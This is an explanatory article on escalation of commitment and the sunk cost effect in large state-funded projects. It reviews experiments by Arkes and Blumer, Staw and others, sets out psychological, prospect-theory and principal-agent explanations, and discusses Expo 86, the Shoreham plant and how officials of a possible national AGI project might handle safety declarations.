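# Escalation of commitment and sunk costs in large state-funded technology projects

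## What sunk costs and escalation of commitment are

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Researchers in psychology, economics and international relations have looked for it in students given imaginary budgets, in companies, and in governments at war. The most common explanation starts from sunk costs, which are money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. Economists hold that sunk costs should not affect what to do next, but people give them weight anyway. The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it, rather than because of its future costs and benefits.

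Large state-funded technology and construction projects are a natural place to look for sunk-cost reasoning, because they run for years on government money and politicians have to defend them in public. In November 1981, the US Senate debated the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project. Senator Denton argued that terminating a project after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer (1985) open *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* with this remark, but concede that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives. The remark is therefore good evidence of which argument Denton expected to persuade people, but weaker evidence of his own motives.

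Arkes and Blumer's clearest demonstration of the sunk cost effect is a hypothetical choice between two ski trips. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for a trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and that both trips were on the same weekend, with no refunds. The money was gone whichever trip they took, so the only relevant difference was expected enjoyment, which favored Wisconsin, but 33 of 61 chose Michigan. In a field test, Arkes and Blumer sold theatre season tickets at full price or at one of two discounts, assigned at random. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, against about 3.3 in the two discount groups. The groups were small, and the difference was no longer significant over the last five plays.

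Both studies show the sunk cost effect without escalation of commitment, since nothing is failing in either and nobody gets bad news. Escalation can also happen when nobody cares about the money already spent. A manager may keep a doomed project alive because cancelling it would end the manager's job, because a committee has stopped tolerating dissent, or because the engineers sincerely believe that the fix is a month away. *Escalation of Commitment Behaviour* (Rice, 2010), a doctoral thesis that reviews the whole literature, therefore treats the sunk cost effect as one cause of escalation among many. Barry Staw, whose 1976 experiment on business students opened the field, later grouped the causes into project, psychological, social and organisational ones.

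The terminology obscures the difference between escalation and the sunk cost effect. Rice counted at least 27 labels for roughly the same behaviour, among them "entrapment", "too much invested to quit" and "the Concorde fallacy" (after the Anglo-French supersonic airliner), and found authors declaring them synonyms without checking. Readers therefore need to check what each study of "escalation" measured, since it may show that people persisted without showing anything about sunk costs. The difference also matters in practice, because a lecture on sunk costs will do little to sway an official who is protecting a career.

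### The forward-looking rule

Under the forward-looking rule, a choice should depend only on its future costs and benefits, compared with those of the best alternative. Where the sunk cost effect is a mistake, it is because it breaks this rule.

Suppose a project has spent 900 and needs 100 more to finish. If the finished result will be worth 80, the rule is to stop, because spending another 100 would return only 80. If the result will be worth 150, the rule is to finish, unless the 100 would earn more elsewhere. The 900 affects neither answer because it has been spent whether the project stops or continues.

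| Value of the result | Balance if the project finishes | Balance if it stops | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 80 − 900 − 100 = −920 | −900 | Stop |
| 150 | 150 − 900 − 100 = −850 | −900 | Finish |
| 150, but the 100 would bring in 170 elsewhere | −850 | −900 − 100 + 170 = −830 | Stop and spend the 100 elsewhere |

The 900 appears in both columns of every row, so it cancels out. If V is the value of the result, C is the cost still to come and A is the net gain from the best other use of the money, the project should be finished when V − C is greater than A, regardless of the amount already spent.

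In the middle row, the project loses 850 over its life, but finishing it is still correct. People who want to finish so that the 900 "won't go to waste" break the rule, and so do people who want to scrap the project because it can never earn back its 1,000.

Real projects are harder than this, mostly because it takes care to identify which costs are sunk. If the half-built machine would sell for 60, then 60 of the 900 is recoverable and was never a sunk cost. Stopping now brings in 60, while finishing the version worth 150 brings in a net 50, so stopping becomes the better choice. Cancellation penalties favour finishing. Rice cites one scheme that counts the costs of exit as sunk costs, but a penalty that nobody has yet paid is a future cost and belongs in the calculation. With a penalty of 30 for cancelling, finishing the version worth 80 (a loss of 20) is cheaper than stopping (a loss of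 30). Past spending can also be informative. If the project's managers first promised to do the work for 300 and have now spent 900, their promise that 100 more will finish it deserves suspicion. That history should change the estimate of C, though it gives no reason to value the 900 itself.

These complications also make the effect hard to isolate in an experiment about a project. In the best-known of Arkes and Blumer's questions, students played the president of an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. The work was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 would still spend the last 10% to finish the project. Other students faced the same rival but had spent nothing. When an employee suggested using the last $1 million of their research funds to build such a plane, only 10 of 60 agreed.

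The gap is very large, but $1 million completes a $10 million plane in one story and pays for a whole plane in the other. To address this difference, Arkes and Blumer reran the second story with a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 said yes. The planes were now comparable, but the students had to spend ten times as much. A tighter control would have offered someone a nearly finished plane for nothing and asked whether to spend the last $1 million on it. The ski-trip question doesn't have this flaw, and its answers split almost evenly, so the radar-plane result probably overstates the size of the effect.

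### Funding decisions and safety declarations

Everything so far, like most research on escalation, concerns funding decisions, meaning decisions to continue, expand or cancel a project. The question about advanced AI concerns safety declarations, which are official judgments that a technology is safe enough to use for a stated purpose. Findings about funding decisions do not automatically apply to safety declarations.

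One reason is that a senator can argue for continuing a project because $1.1 billion is too much to waste, but nobody can argue that a reactor is safe because it was expensive. A safety declaration is supposed to rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. What the system cost is irrelevant to that argument. If past spending affects the declaration, it has to do so indirectly, through how officials read an ambiguous test, how much evidence they ask for before they sign, or whom they choose to sign.

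One result from Arkes and Blumer bears on the first of these routes. They gave the radar-plane stories to new students and asked them to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. Students whose story said they had already spent money on the plane gave an average of 41, compared with 34 for the others. The difference is modest, and the question was about financial success rather than safety. But the result shows a shift in what people believed, whereas the other questions only measured what they chose to do. Arkes and Blumer could not say whether the extra confidence led people to continue or resulted from their decision to continue. If it comes from making the spending decision, an assessor who never makes one might not develop it.

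Feedback also differs, because a project that overruns produces bills, while a mistaken safety declaration may produce no bad news until there is an accident. Since escalation of commitment requires evidence of failure, the term applies to a safety declaration only where officials had warning signs and went ahead regardless.

The two kinds of decision are connected, because a refusal on safety grounds can strand the whole investment. A project's backers can try to exploit this by committing money before the decision is made. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted new plants under construction before opponents could challenge the licence, by which time "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Rice reports a similar argument that government agencies can spend heavily on an unlawful project while a court considers whether to halt it, knowing that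 judges dislike wasting public funds. Neither source establishes how often a regulator or a court has given way to this tactic.

### What a national AGI project would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A national AGI project would centralise AGI development under one government's direction. No such project is known to exist, but one could be secret, as the Manhattan Project was. That project built the first atomic bombs and is the usual model for the idea.

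The proposal gained official support in Washington in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred the Apollo moon programme as a model, arguing that a secret military effort would lose public trust. They estimated that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of US gross domestic product a year, equivalent to $100 billion today.

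Unlike the Commission, which had made a recommendation, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI company, made a forecast. In the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, with Congress appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power and a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. The government would not have to nationalise the AI companies, because it could contract with them much as the Pentagon does with Boeing, or form a joint venture with them and the large cloud providers.

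Aschenbrenner also imagined the kind of decision such a project would face. The safety measurements look ambiguous, a three-month delay would give more confidence, and according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. The pressure in this dilemma comes from the rival, not from sunk costs, but an outsider who saw the project rush its safety declaration would have trouble telling which of the two was the cause.

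As of late 2026, the US government's largest AI research programme is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as an effort, led by the Department of Energy, to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. According to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026), federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, and in July 2026 the programme selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. That commitment is about a twentieth of the spending that Chessen and Martell's comparison implies for a single year.

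The money is also spread widely, so the government's reputation doesn't depend on a single flagship project. According to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, universities led 168 of those projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, and the programme drops weak projects after short cycles, much as venture capitalists do. Further awards in October brought the first-year total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

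In that last title, "super intelligence" means AI. A presidential order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence". A few days later President Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, whose name makes it sound much more like a national AGI project than it is. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, and that it has no budget or statutory authority. Gibbons observes that the heads of private companies still decide whether to release a frontier model. Any claim about how a national AGI project would behave therefore relies on analogy with older projects.

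### Three views of why states persist

Researchers disagree about what those older projects teach. Desai and Chulkov's *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects* reviews explanations for overruns in information-systems projects and divides them into theories of irrational and rational escalation. For a state project, the rational kind needs to be divided again, because escalation that is rational for a minister or a contractor may be bad for the public.

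One view is that past investment biases decision-makers, who misjudge the prospects of projects they have committed to and keep funding them to avoid admitting an error. Another is that projects continue for career and political reasons, because officials, politicians and contractors may recognize the failure but would lose more by stopping than by continuing. A third is that persistence is often reasonable, because finishing can be the better choice when only future costs and benefits are counted, and that states do stop projects when it is not.

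## The view that past investment biases the people who decide

Psychologists who hold this view argue that bad results can make the person who chose a course of action more likely to continue it. Accepting that the project is failing would mean accepting that they made a mistake, and putting in more money lets them delay that. An official can do this without being dishonest or corrupt, and may sincerely believe that the project is about to recover. This makes the bias harder for an inquiry to detect than a cover-up, because the official isn't hiding a different opinion.

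### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw tested the idea in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) with 240 undergraduate business students, who took part for course credit. Each played the head of finance at a fictitious company whose earnings had been falling for a decade. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reprints the figures from the case, which Staw provided. Ten years earlier, the Industrial Products division had earned $15.3 million a year and Consumer Products $14.4 million, but now each was losing a little under $1 million. The directors had decided to put an extra $10 million into research and development, and all of it had to go to one division.

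The second part of the exercise was set five years later. The directors offered another $20 million, which the student could split between the divisions in any proportion. One division had returned to profit, while the other's losses had grown. In Armstrong and colleagues' version of the case, the first earned $1.3 million in the latest year and the second lost $4.2 million.

Staw varied personal responsibility and the results of the first choice. Half of the students made that choice themselves, while the rest read that another executive had made it and decided only on the $20 million. Within each half, some students learned that the division with the extra $10 million had recovered, and others that it had declined. Staw attached the good or bad figures to whichever division had received the money, so the outcome did not depend on the merits of the choice.

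Students who had chosen which division to fund first and saw it fail gave it 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million. Those who saw their chosen division succeed gave it 46.0%, or about $9.2 million. Bad results made less difference to how much students gave when they had inherited the choice.

The claim rests more on this last comparison (an interaction, in statistical terms) than on the 64.8%. A failing division might need more money than a healthy one, so a student with no pride at stake could reasonably send it more. But the students who inherited the choice saw the same figures, so if bad results led those who had made the choice to send even more, the extra seems to come from having made it. The responsibility effect is people's tendency to invest more after bad results if they made the first decision themselves.

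This inference has some problems. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Economics and Business Review*, point out that the students who made the first choice also had to write a short explanation of it, so they had argued for the division as well as picked it. A real minister has usually done both, so this matters more for the theory than for its application. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raised a more serious objection, which Wallis and Wallis endorse in *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*. People who choose a division presumably prefer it, while people who inherit one may have preferred the other all along. The first group might keep funding their division because they still think it is the better bet, without thinking they made a mistake.

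It's also unclear whether anyone in the experiment decided badly. As Armstrong and colleagues note, the case didn't indicate what return the next dollar would earn in either division, so a student could defend almost any split. Staw's defenders can reply that the difference between the two groups is still evidence of bias. Both groups had the same figures, and who made the first choice doesn't affect either division's prospects, so their answers should have been the same on average.

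In 1982, Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman adapted Staw's design from research budgets to personnel decisions, and again found more escalation among people responsible for the earlier decision. Later attempts to repeat Staw's own experiment had mixed results. Białek and colleagues report a failed replication, while *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

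### How self-justification works

Staw's explanation was self-justification, which means defending an earlier choice, to oneself or to others, to avoid admitting an error. Bad results conflict with the self-image of someone who chose a course freely and thinks of themselves as competent. That person can remove the conflict by conceding that the choice was poor, which hurts immediately, or by concluding that it was sound and only needs more time or money.

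Spending more on a troubled project helps people believe that their original choice was right, because it is what they would do if it were. If the new money rescues the project, the choice will look right after all. If the new money also fails, they have a larger error to admit and a stronger motive not to admit it. In a 1981 paper, Staw called this "a cycle of escalating commitment" and explained that it arises because people who suffer a setback can often recoup their losses by committing more to the same course. The cycle therefore depends on the project still having a plausible chance of recovery. Large technology projects usually have such a chance for years, because the decisive test is still to come.

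Staw's 1981 paper also considered the need to justify a decision to other people. An official who has privately accepted the mistake may still need to look competent to colleagues, voters or a finance ministry, and Staw held that this need reinforces the need for self-justification. In 1979, Fox and Staw had studied two pressures on administrators, job insecurity and resistance to their policy, and found that "trapped administrators" were more committed to an earlier course than others. Here the psychological view comes close to the claim that officials are protecting their careers, but it holds that they believe their own defence of the project and no longer see that it is failing, whereas officials protecting their careers know that it is.

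Self-justification resembles cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which Leon Festinger described in a 1957 theory. In experiments on dissonance, people who had put effort into an unpleasant task rated it more highly afterwards. Arkes and Blumer doubted that this explains why sunk costs influence people. They argued that people who are losing money on an investment don't usually grow fond of it and are more often distressed by it. They proposed a simpler motive, that people hate to look wasteful.

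### The wish not to look wasteful

Arkes and Blumer tested this motive by asking students to imagine buying a TV dinner on sale for $3, inviting a friend over, and then paying $5 for a second, identical dinner because the sale ones had sold out. The friend cancels when both dinners are hot, and one has to be thrown away. There is no reason to prefer either dinner, and 66 of the 89 students had no preference, but 21 of the 23 who did chose to eat the $5 one. Nobody in the story had made a bad decision that needed defending, so self-justification is a poor explanation for their choice.

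In another experiment, the wish not to look wasteful made people less willing to spend. Students played the owner of a printing company who had just paid $200,000 for either delivery trucks or a new printing press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offered them a press for $10,000 that ran 50% faster than their current one at about half the cost. Of the students who had bought trucks, 49 of 64 took the offer, compared with 43 of 81 who had bought a press, although the proportional improvement was the same. One reason students gave for declining was "I already have a good, new press that costs a lot of money". The result held when Arkes and Blumer reran the experiment with the absolute speeds of the machines matched.

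People can protect an earlier purchase by spending more on it, but also by turning down something better. A government might, for example, reject a cheap foreign alternative to its own half-built system because buying the alternative would make the earlier spending look foolish.

The senators who defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981 spoke openly of waste. Senator Sasser said that completing the canal was not a waste, but that stopping so late would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". This reasoning assumes that cancellation causes the waste. Under the forward-looking rule, if the canal was a bad investment, the money was wasted when it was spent, and cancelling only makes the waste visible. Arkes and Blumer recall a similar argument from the Vietnam War, when some people opposed ending the fighting before total victory on the grounds that it would waste the lives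 already lost.

### How strong Arkes and Blumer's evidence is

Arkes and Blumer called the sunk cost effect "a robust judgment error", and one of their best arguments is that education did not reduce it. They gave the ski-trip question, in which the less enjoyable Michigan trip had cost more, to students who had learned about sunk costs that semester from their economics textbook and lectures. The students' own economics professor handed out the questionnaire in class, yet 20 of 61 chose Michigan, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. This result gives little reason to expect that cabinet members who know about sunk costs would avoid the error.

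Across all three groups in this rerun, 61 of 181 students, or about a third, chose Michigan, compared with more than half in the original experiment. The effect was still there, but its size depended a good deal on who was answering.

In a further variation, students imagined that a radio station had given them a free trip to either Michigan, worth $100, or Wisconsin, worth $50, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 86 students, 44 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer wanted to see whether the effect would weaken when people had no money of their own at stake, and it didn't. But these students had no sunk cost, so something else must have drawn about half of them to the trip they expected to enjoy less. They may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality, or disliked passing up the more valuable prize. Some of the students who chose Michigan in the original question probably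 had the same reasons.

The theatre experiment avoids this problem because every buyer received the same season ticket. The normal price was $15, and the ticket seller described the discounts of $2 and $7 as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer also ruled out the possibility that discount buyers went less often because they had more money for other entertainment, since a $2 saving came to about six cents a week. But the statistical evidence is weak. Full-price buyers used more tickets in the first half of the season than either discount group, but the differences were significant only on one-tailed tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction. Neither would have been significant on the stricter two-tailed tests. And if people attend more because they paid more, those who saved $7 should have gone less often than those who saved $2, but the two groups used almost the same number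 of tickets (3.29 and 3.32).

The most useful result on personal responsibility comes from a new version of the radar-plane question. Instead of imagining themselves as the airline's president, students judged from outside whether "Acme Airlines" should finish its outclassed plane. Of 58 students, 37 (64%) said yes, compared with 85% of those who had played the president. Of 37 students told that Acme had spent nothing, only 2 would have started the plane, though this comparison, like the original one, sets building a whole plane against finishing the last tenth of one. Being in charge made a difference, as Staw would predict, but a motive that requires personal responsibility can't explain why most of the outsiders also wanted to finish the plane, since they had no decision of their own to justify.

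### Risk-seeking after losses

Prospect theory offers an explanation that doesn't depend on pride. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar matters less than the one before. Losing $10 hurts much more when someone has lost nothing than when they have already lost $100. Someone who is already deep in loss therefore minds losing a bit more much less than they would value getting back to zero.

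Suppose a project has spent $100 million and produced nothing of value. Finishing it will cost another $20 million, with a 15% chance of a result worth $120 million and an 85% chance of nothing. On average, the $20 million brings back $18 million (15% of $120 million), so under the forward-looking rule the project should stop.

In prospect theory, each additional unit of loss or gain is felt less than the one before. A simple way to model this is to set the pain of a loss, or the pleasure of a gain, equal to the square root of its size. For a decision-maker who counts from the start of the project, success brings the total back to zero and failure takes it to −120. For one who writes off the past and counts from today, success is a gain of 100 and failure is a loss of 20.

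| Counting from | Value of stopping | Value of continuing | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The start of the project | −√100 = −10 | 0.15 × 0 − 0.85 × √120 = −9.3 | Continue |
| Today | 0 | 0.15 × √100 − 0.85 × √20 = −2.3 | Stop |

The money and the odds are the same in both rows, and changing only the reference point reverses the decision. People in the first row can reach their decision without misjudging the project's chances or caring that they started it.

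Glen Whyte applied this idea to escalation in 1986. In a passage that Wallis and Wallis quote, he argued that a decision after bad results is "construed as a choice between losses", whereas after good results people see a choice between gains and become cautious. That would explain why students in Staw's experiment gave more to their own division when it was failing. Arkes and Blumer mention a parallel at the racetrack, where long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors are behind.

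Prospect theory also includes a certainty effect, which makes a certain loss feel worse than the value curve alone would imply. Cancelling a project makes its loss certain, while continuing leaves some hope of avoiding it, however remote.

Gambles can't be the whole story, because people also honour sunk costs when no risk is involved. Richard Thaler extended the theory to such cases with an example about two friends who have tickets to a football game. One got his ticket free and the other paid $12. A blizzard begins, and the game would be just enjoyable enough to make up for the storm, so the friend with the free ticket doesn't mind whether they go. The friend who paid wants to go. If v is the value of a gain or loss, g the game and c the cost of sitting through the storm, then v(g) = −v(−c), and Thaler's claim is that

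v(g) + v(−(c + 12)) > v(−12).

The left side is the value of going, and the right side is the value of staying home. With the square-root curve and a storm as bad as losing $36, going has a value of 6 − √48, or about −0.9, and staying has a value of −√12, or about −3.5. The storm adds less pain than it would on its own because the friend has already lost $12.

The result depends on the friend adding the ticket and the storm together into one loss, while counting the pleasure of the game separately. If the friend treated the ticket as a closed account, the same v(−12) would appear on both sides, and this friend would be indifferent too. So the theory predicts a sunk cost effect only when people combine the old loss with the new one. It also doesn't explain why people find it so hard to accept a certain loss, which Arkes and Blumer thought the fear of looking wasteful helped explain.

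### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations predict different behavior when a new manager inherits a losing project. Under self-justification, the newcomer should find it easier to stop, because someone else made the error. Under prospect theory, the choice depends on whether the newcomer counts the earlier loss as their own. A minister who takes over a project that is $100 million down, and who has to answer for that figure in parliament, may count it and gamble on continuing, as the predecessor did, while a minister who starts from zero would stop. The wish not to look wasteful should largely survive the handover, since cancelling would still seem to throw the $100 million away, whoever spent it.

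| Question | Self-justification | Risk-seeking after losses | Wish not to look wasteful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a new manager feel less pressure to continue? | Yes | Only if the manager writes off the old loss | Not much |
| Does the pressure remain when there is no chance of recovering the money? | Yes, while the manager can still deny the error | No | Yes, if finishing leaves something to show |
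| Does the manager overrate the project's chances? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

The evidence does not clearly favor one explanation. If Staw's result holds, responsibility matters, and prospect theory has trouble explaining why unless students who inherited the choice also started from a fresh reference point. But the Acme result suggests that much of the effect remains without any responsibility. The students who had already spent money on the radar-evading plane were somewhat more confident that it would succeed, which fits self-justification better than a gamble made with a realistic view of the odds. This difference in confidence was small compared with the difference in how many chose to go ahead, so overoptimism probably explains only part of the effect.

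Self-justification predicts that, in a national AGI project, the leaders who chose the technical approach would be more likely than a successor to read ambiguous safety tests as reassuring. Risk-seeking predicts that even leaders who read the tests correctly would be tempted to call the flagship model safe, because withholding it would make the loss certain, while releasing it would keep a chance of success.

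## The view that careers and politics keep projects going

An official may know that a project is failing and still have good personal reasons to continue it. By cancelling it, the official could lose a promotion, an election or a reputation for sound judgement, while the public pays if it continues. In this account, the official reasons soundly and considers only future gains and losses, as the forward-looking rule requires, but weighs their own rather than the public's.

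### The principal-agent account

Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has separate interests and usually knows more about the job. In a state project, the public is the principal and the official is the agent. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) attributes escalation to this gap in knowledge combined with the agent's concern for reputation. *Of Sinking and Escalating* (Gely, 1998) quotes their thesis that escalation is part of "a larger phenomenon of hiding private information on human capital", where human capital means the agent's own ability.

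Suppose a minister picks one of two reactor designs, and few outsiders can judge which is better. Some years later, the minister's engineers report privately that the chosen design is poor. Cancelling it would show everyone that the minister had chosen badly, including anyone considering the minister for a bigger job. Continuing keeps the bad news private for now, and the design may still work.

Some simple numbers show how far the two sets of interests can diverge. Continuing costs the public 100 and has a 20% chance of yielding 300, so the public can expect 0.2 × 300 − 100 = −40, and should stop. The official loses 10 in reputation by stopping now. If the official continues, there is an 80% chance of failure, which costs the same 10, and a 20% chance of success, which brings a gain of 5:

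0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 5 = −7.

Losing 7 is better than losing 10, so the official continues. The public loses an expected 40 so that the official can save 3.

The 20% chance of success hardly matters to the official's choice. If p is the chance of success, the official continues whenever 5p − 10(1 − p) is greater than −10, which reduces to 15p > 0, so any chance of success is enough. The public should continue only if 300p is greater than 100, so they disagree whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three.

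This result assumes that failing later hurts the official no more than stopping today. Extra spending could make a later failure more embarrassing, but with a 20% chance of success, the penalty for failure would have to rise from 10 to more than 13.75 before the official preferred to stop. An official who expects to have left the post by then may face a smaller penalty. The official would also cancel the project if the penalty for stopping fell below 7.

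The money already spent is not part of any of these calculations, but it can still matter indirectly, because a minister who cancels a project after spending $5 billion will probably look worse than one who cancels after spending $50 million.

This explanation depends largely on secrecy. If the public could see that the chance of success was only 20%, it could order the official to stop, and the cancellation would reveal nothing new about the official's judgement. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009) tested this part of the theory in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* and found that unequal information played a key role in when people escalated. They add that an organisation can reduce escalation by changing who knows what and what it rewards, without changing anyone's psychology.

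### Whether people trust those who persist

The example assumes that stopping damages a reputation. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested that assumption in *Staying the Course*, which reports three experiments. They recruited 3,888 Americans and analysed 2,620 after excluding those who failed comprehension checks. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance for all three experiments. The idea came from senior executives on a training course, who defended their own escalation by arguing that abandoning a commitment is politically damaging, especially in diplomacy.

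In the first experiment, 429 people read a version of Arkes and Blumer's radar-plane story. Some read that the chief executive finished the outclassed product, and others that the executive cut the company's losses. Readers rated the executive who persisted higher on integrity and benevolence, both by about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference for ability was less than half as large and not statistically significant. But readers also rated the persistent executive as funnier, and the effects on integrity and benevolence were not significantly larger than the effect on humour. Some of the extra trust may therefore have been general liking.

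The second experiment used small sums of real money. Each of 602 observers could send any part of a bonus payment to another person, knowing that the experimenters would triple the amount sent and that the recipient could choose how much to give back. The observers first learned whether this person, who was fictitious, had finished or abandoned the outclassed product. They sent an average of 60% of their money to people who had finished it and 47% to people who had abandoned it. Dorison and colleagues calculated the relative difference as 29%, using unrounded figures.

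These results support the claim that persistence earns trust, but participants in the experiments never learned how the product fared. An official also has to consider how people will react if the project fails. A 1980 study by Staw and Jerry Ross partly addresses this. According to *Pride before the fall* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2017), Staw and Ross found that people thought most highly of leaders who stuck to one course and eventually succeeded, and called this the "hero effect". It corresponds to the gain of 5 in the example above.

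It is harder to show that people persist in order to earn this trust. In the third experiment by Dorison and colleagues, 1,589 people made the decision about the product themselves. Some knew that an observer would see their choice and might send them more or less money because of it, while others knew that their choice would stay private. Being observed made no detectable difference to how often people escalated, although it should have made escalation more common if people escalate to protect a reputation. The odds of escalating were 1.05 times as high with an observer (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32).

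Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so fully that they apply them even in private. That is possible, but the career explanation then loses much of what made it distinctive, because people who persist in private out of habit are no longer calculating how stopping would hurt them. People who chose to finish the product also later returned 35% of the money that observers had entrusted to them, compared with 31% for those who abandoned it. This difference also suggests a motive other than calculation, since some people may simply tend to keep commitments.

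Ronay and colleagues found that an audience affects some people more than others. To measure confidence, they gave students a general-knowledge quiz, with questions such as how many days a hen takes to incubate an egg, and asked how sure they were of each answer. They then tested whether people who were more confident than their accuracy justified also put more money into failing investments.

They ran four studies, and the first two gave opposite results. In the first, 105 students met in small groups and expected to justify their investments to the group afterwards. The students considered investing €1,000 in a company whose expected return fell over three rounds from €1,300 to €1,030 and then to €860. In the last round, when investing no longer made sense, the more confident students were more willing to continue. In the second study, 121 students worked alone on a version of Staw's two-division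 exercise, and the more confident students gave less to the division they had originally chosen. The students gave that division an average of €10.5 million of the €20 million available, which is not significantly different from an even split.

Ronay and colleagues then ran two studies that each compared public and private decisions, the first with 108 students and the second with 380 people online. Across all four studies combined, the correlation between confidence and escalation was 0.20 when people expected to answer for their decisions in public and −0.13 when they did not. Only the public correlation was statistically significant, and it is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation between people. In the online study, the difference between the public and private conditions was not statistically significant.

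In both later studies, as in the work by Dorison and colleagues, people did not escalate more on average when they were accountable to others. Having an audience seems to have made confident people more likely to persist, but it had little effect, or the opposite effect, on the rest. This may still matter for state projects, because cautious people rarely get to launch one. The reason for the pattern is uncertain. Confident people in the public condition were more likely to think that their product would help their careers, which fits the theory, but how much people cared about their teammates' opinion, measured directly, did not explain the result.

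### From individuals to organisations

A large project outlasts most of the people who run it, so one official's concern for their reputation can explain only part of its life. Ross and Staw therefore looked for causes within the organisation. Gely sorts these structural causes into inertia, political alliances and institutional identity. Inertia arises because stopping a product line means redundancies, broken contracts and a reorganisation. Suppliers and departments that exist because of the product line will also lobby for its survival. And an organisation may see one activity as its purpose. When Pan Am was losing money, the airline sold its profitable hotels and its New York skyscraper but kept flying the routes that were causing the losses.

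The way organisations make decisions can also create inertia. Gely describes a gambling experiment in which players paid for every further attempt to win a prize. Some had to say "stop" to leave the game, while others had to say "go on" to stay in it. The players who stayed in by default spent more. Similarly, a project that continues unless someone acts to cancel it is more likely to keep going than one that needs a fresh vote every year.

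Ross and Staw developed their theory from Expo 86, the 1986 world's fair in Vancouver. In *Expo 86* (1986), they traced how British Columbia's government kept to its plans while the projected loss rose from $6 million in 1978 to more than $300 million in 1985. They proposed that escalation begins with the project's apparent merits and the psychology of its leaders, and that structural causes can take over later.

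*The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, by Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, summarises how Staw and Ross applied their stages of escalation to the history of Expo 86. British Columbia first approved the fair because the forecasts looked good. The projected cost was $78 million, but it later rose to $1.5 billion. The premier, William Bennett, then argued strongly for the fair and "staked his career on the project", so he might have lost office if he had withdrawn. By the end, pressure from interest groups, the cost of stopping and broader hopes for the region were driving the decision.

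Bennett's position looks much like the official's in the worked example, but Radzicki and colleagues doubt that the fair was a failing project. Bennett told them in an interview that its aims were to draw attention to Vancouver, attract tourists, encourage trade with Pacific countries and redevelop the site. If those benefits were large enough, they could justify a loss of $300 million on running the fair. Neither his answer nor the forecasts of a growing loss can settle the matter. A premier who had continued only to save his career would have given the same answer, and the forecasts left out most of the benefits the province hoped for.

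The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is a clearer failure because it never supplied electricity to customers. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, was a state-regulated private utility, so the project was not strictly state-funded, though the public ended up paying for most of it. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) records how the cost estimates grew.

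| Year of estimate | Cost | Expected completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1965 | $65–75 million | Not given |
| 1967 | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969 | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | $560 million | 1977 |
| Final cost | $5.6 billion | Major construction ended in 1983 |

Some of the increase came from the company's decision in 1969 to raise the plant's planned output from 540 to 820 megawatts. About $2 billion of the final cost was interest. The company blamed most of the rest on safety rules that grew stricter during construction.

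By 1983 the backup diesel generators had failed a test, and Suffolk County, where the plant stood, had withdrawn from evacuation planning. In August 1985 the company nevertheless began running the reactor at up to 5% of capacity, although this would contaminate the plant with radioactivity. Its officials later explained that they had expected to get a full operating licence and that further delay would only have added to the cost. That is a forward-looking argument, and they may have believed it. But the low-power run also removed one reason to stop. According to Ross and Staw, whose figures Gely cites, the plant's salvage value had always been low compared with its cost, and after the run it was zero.

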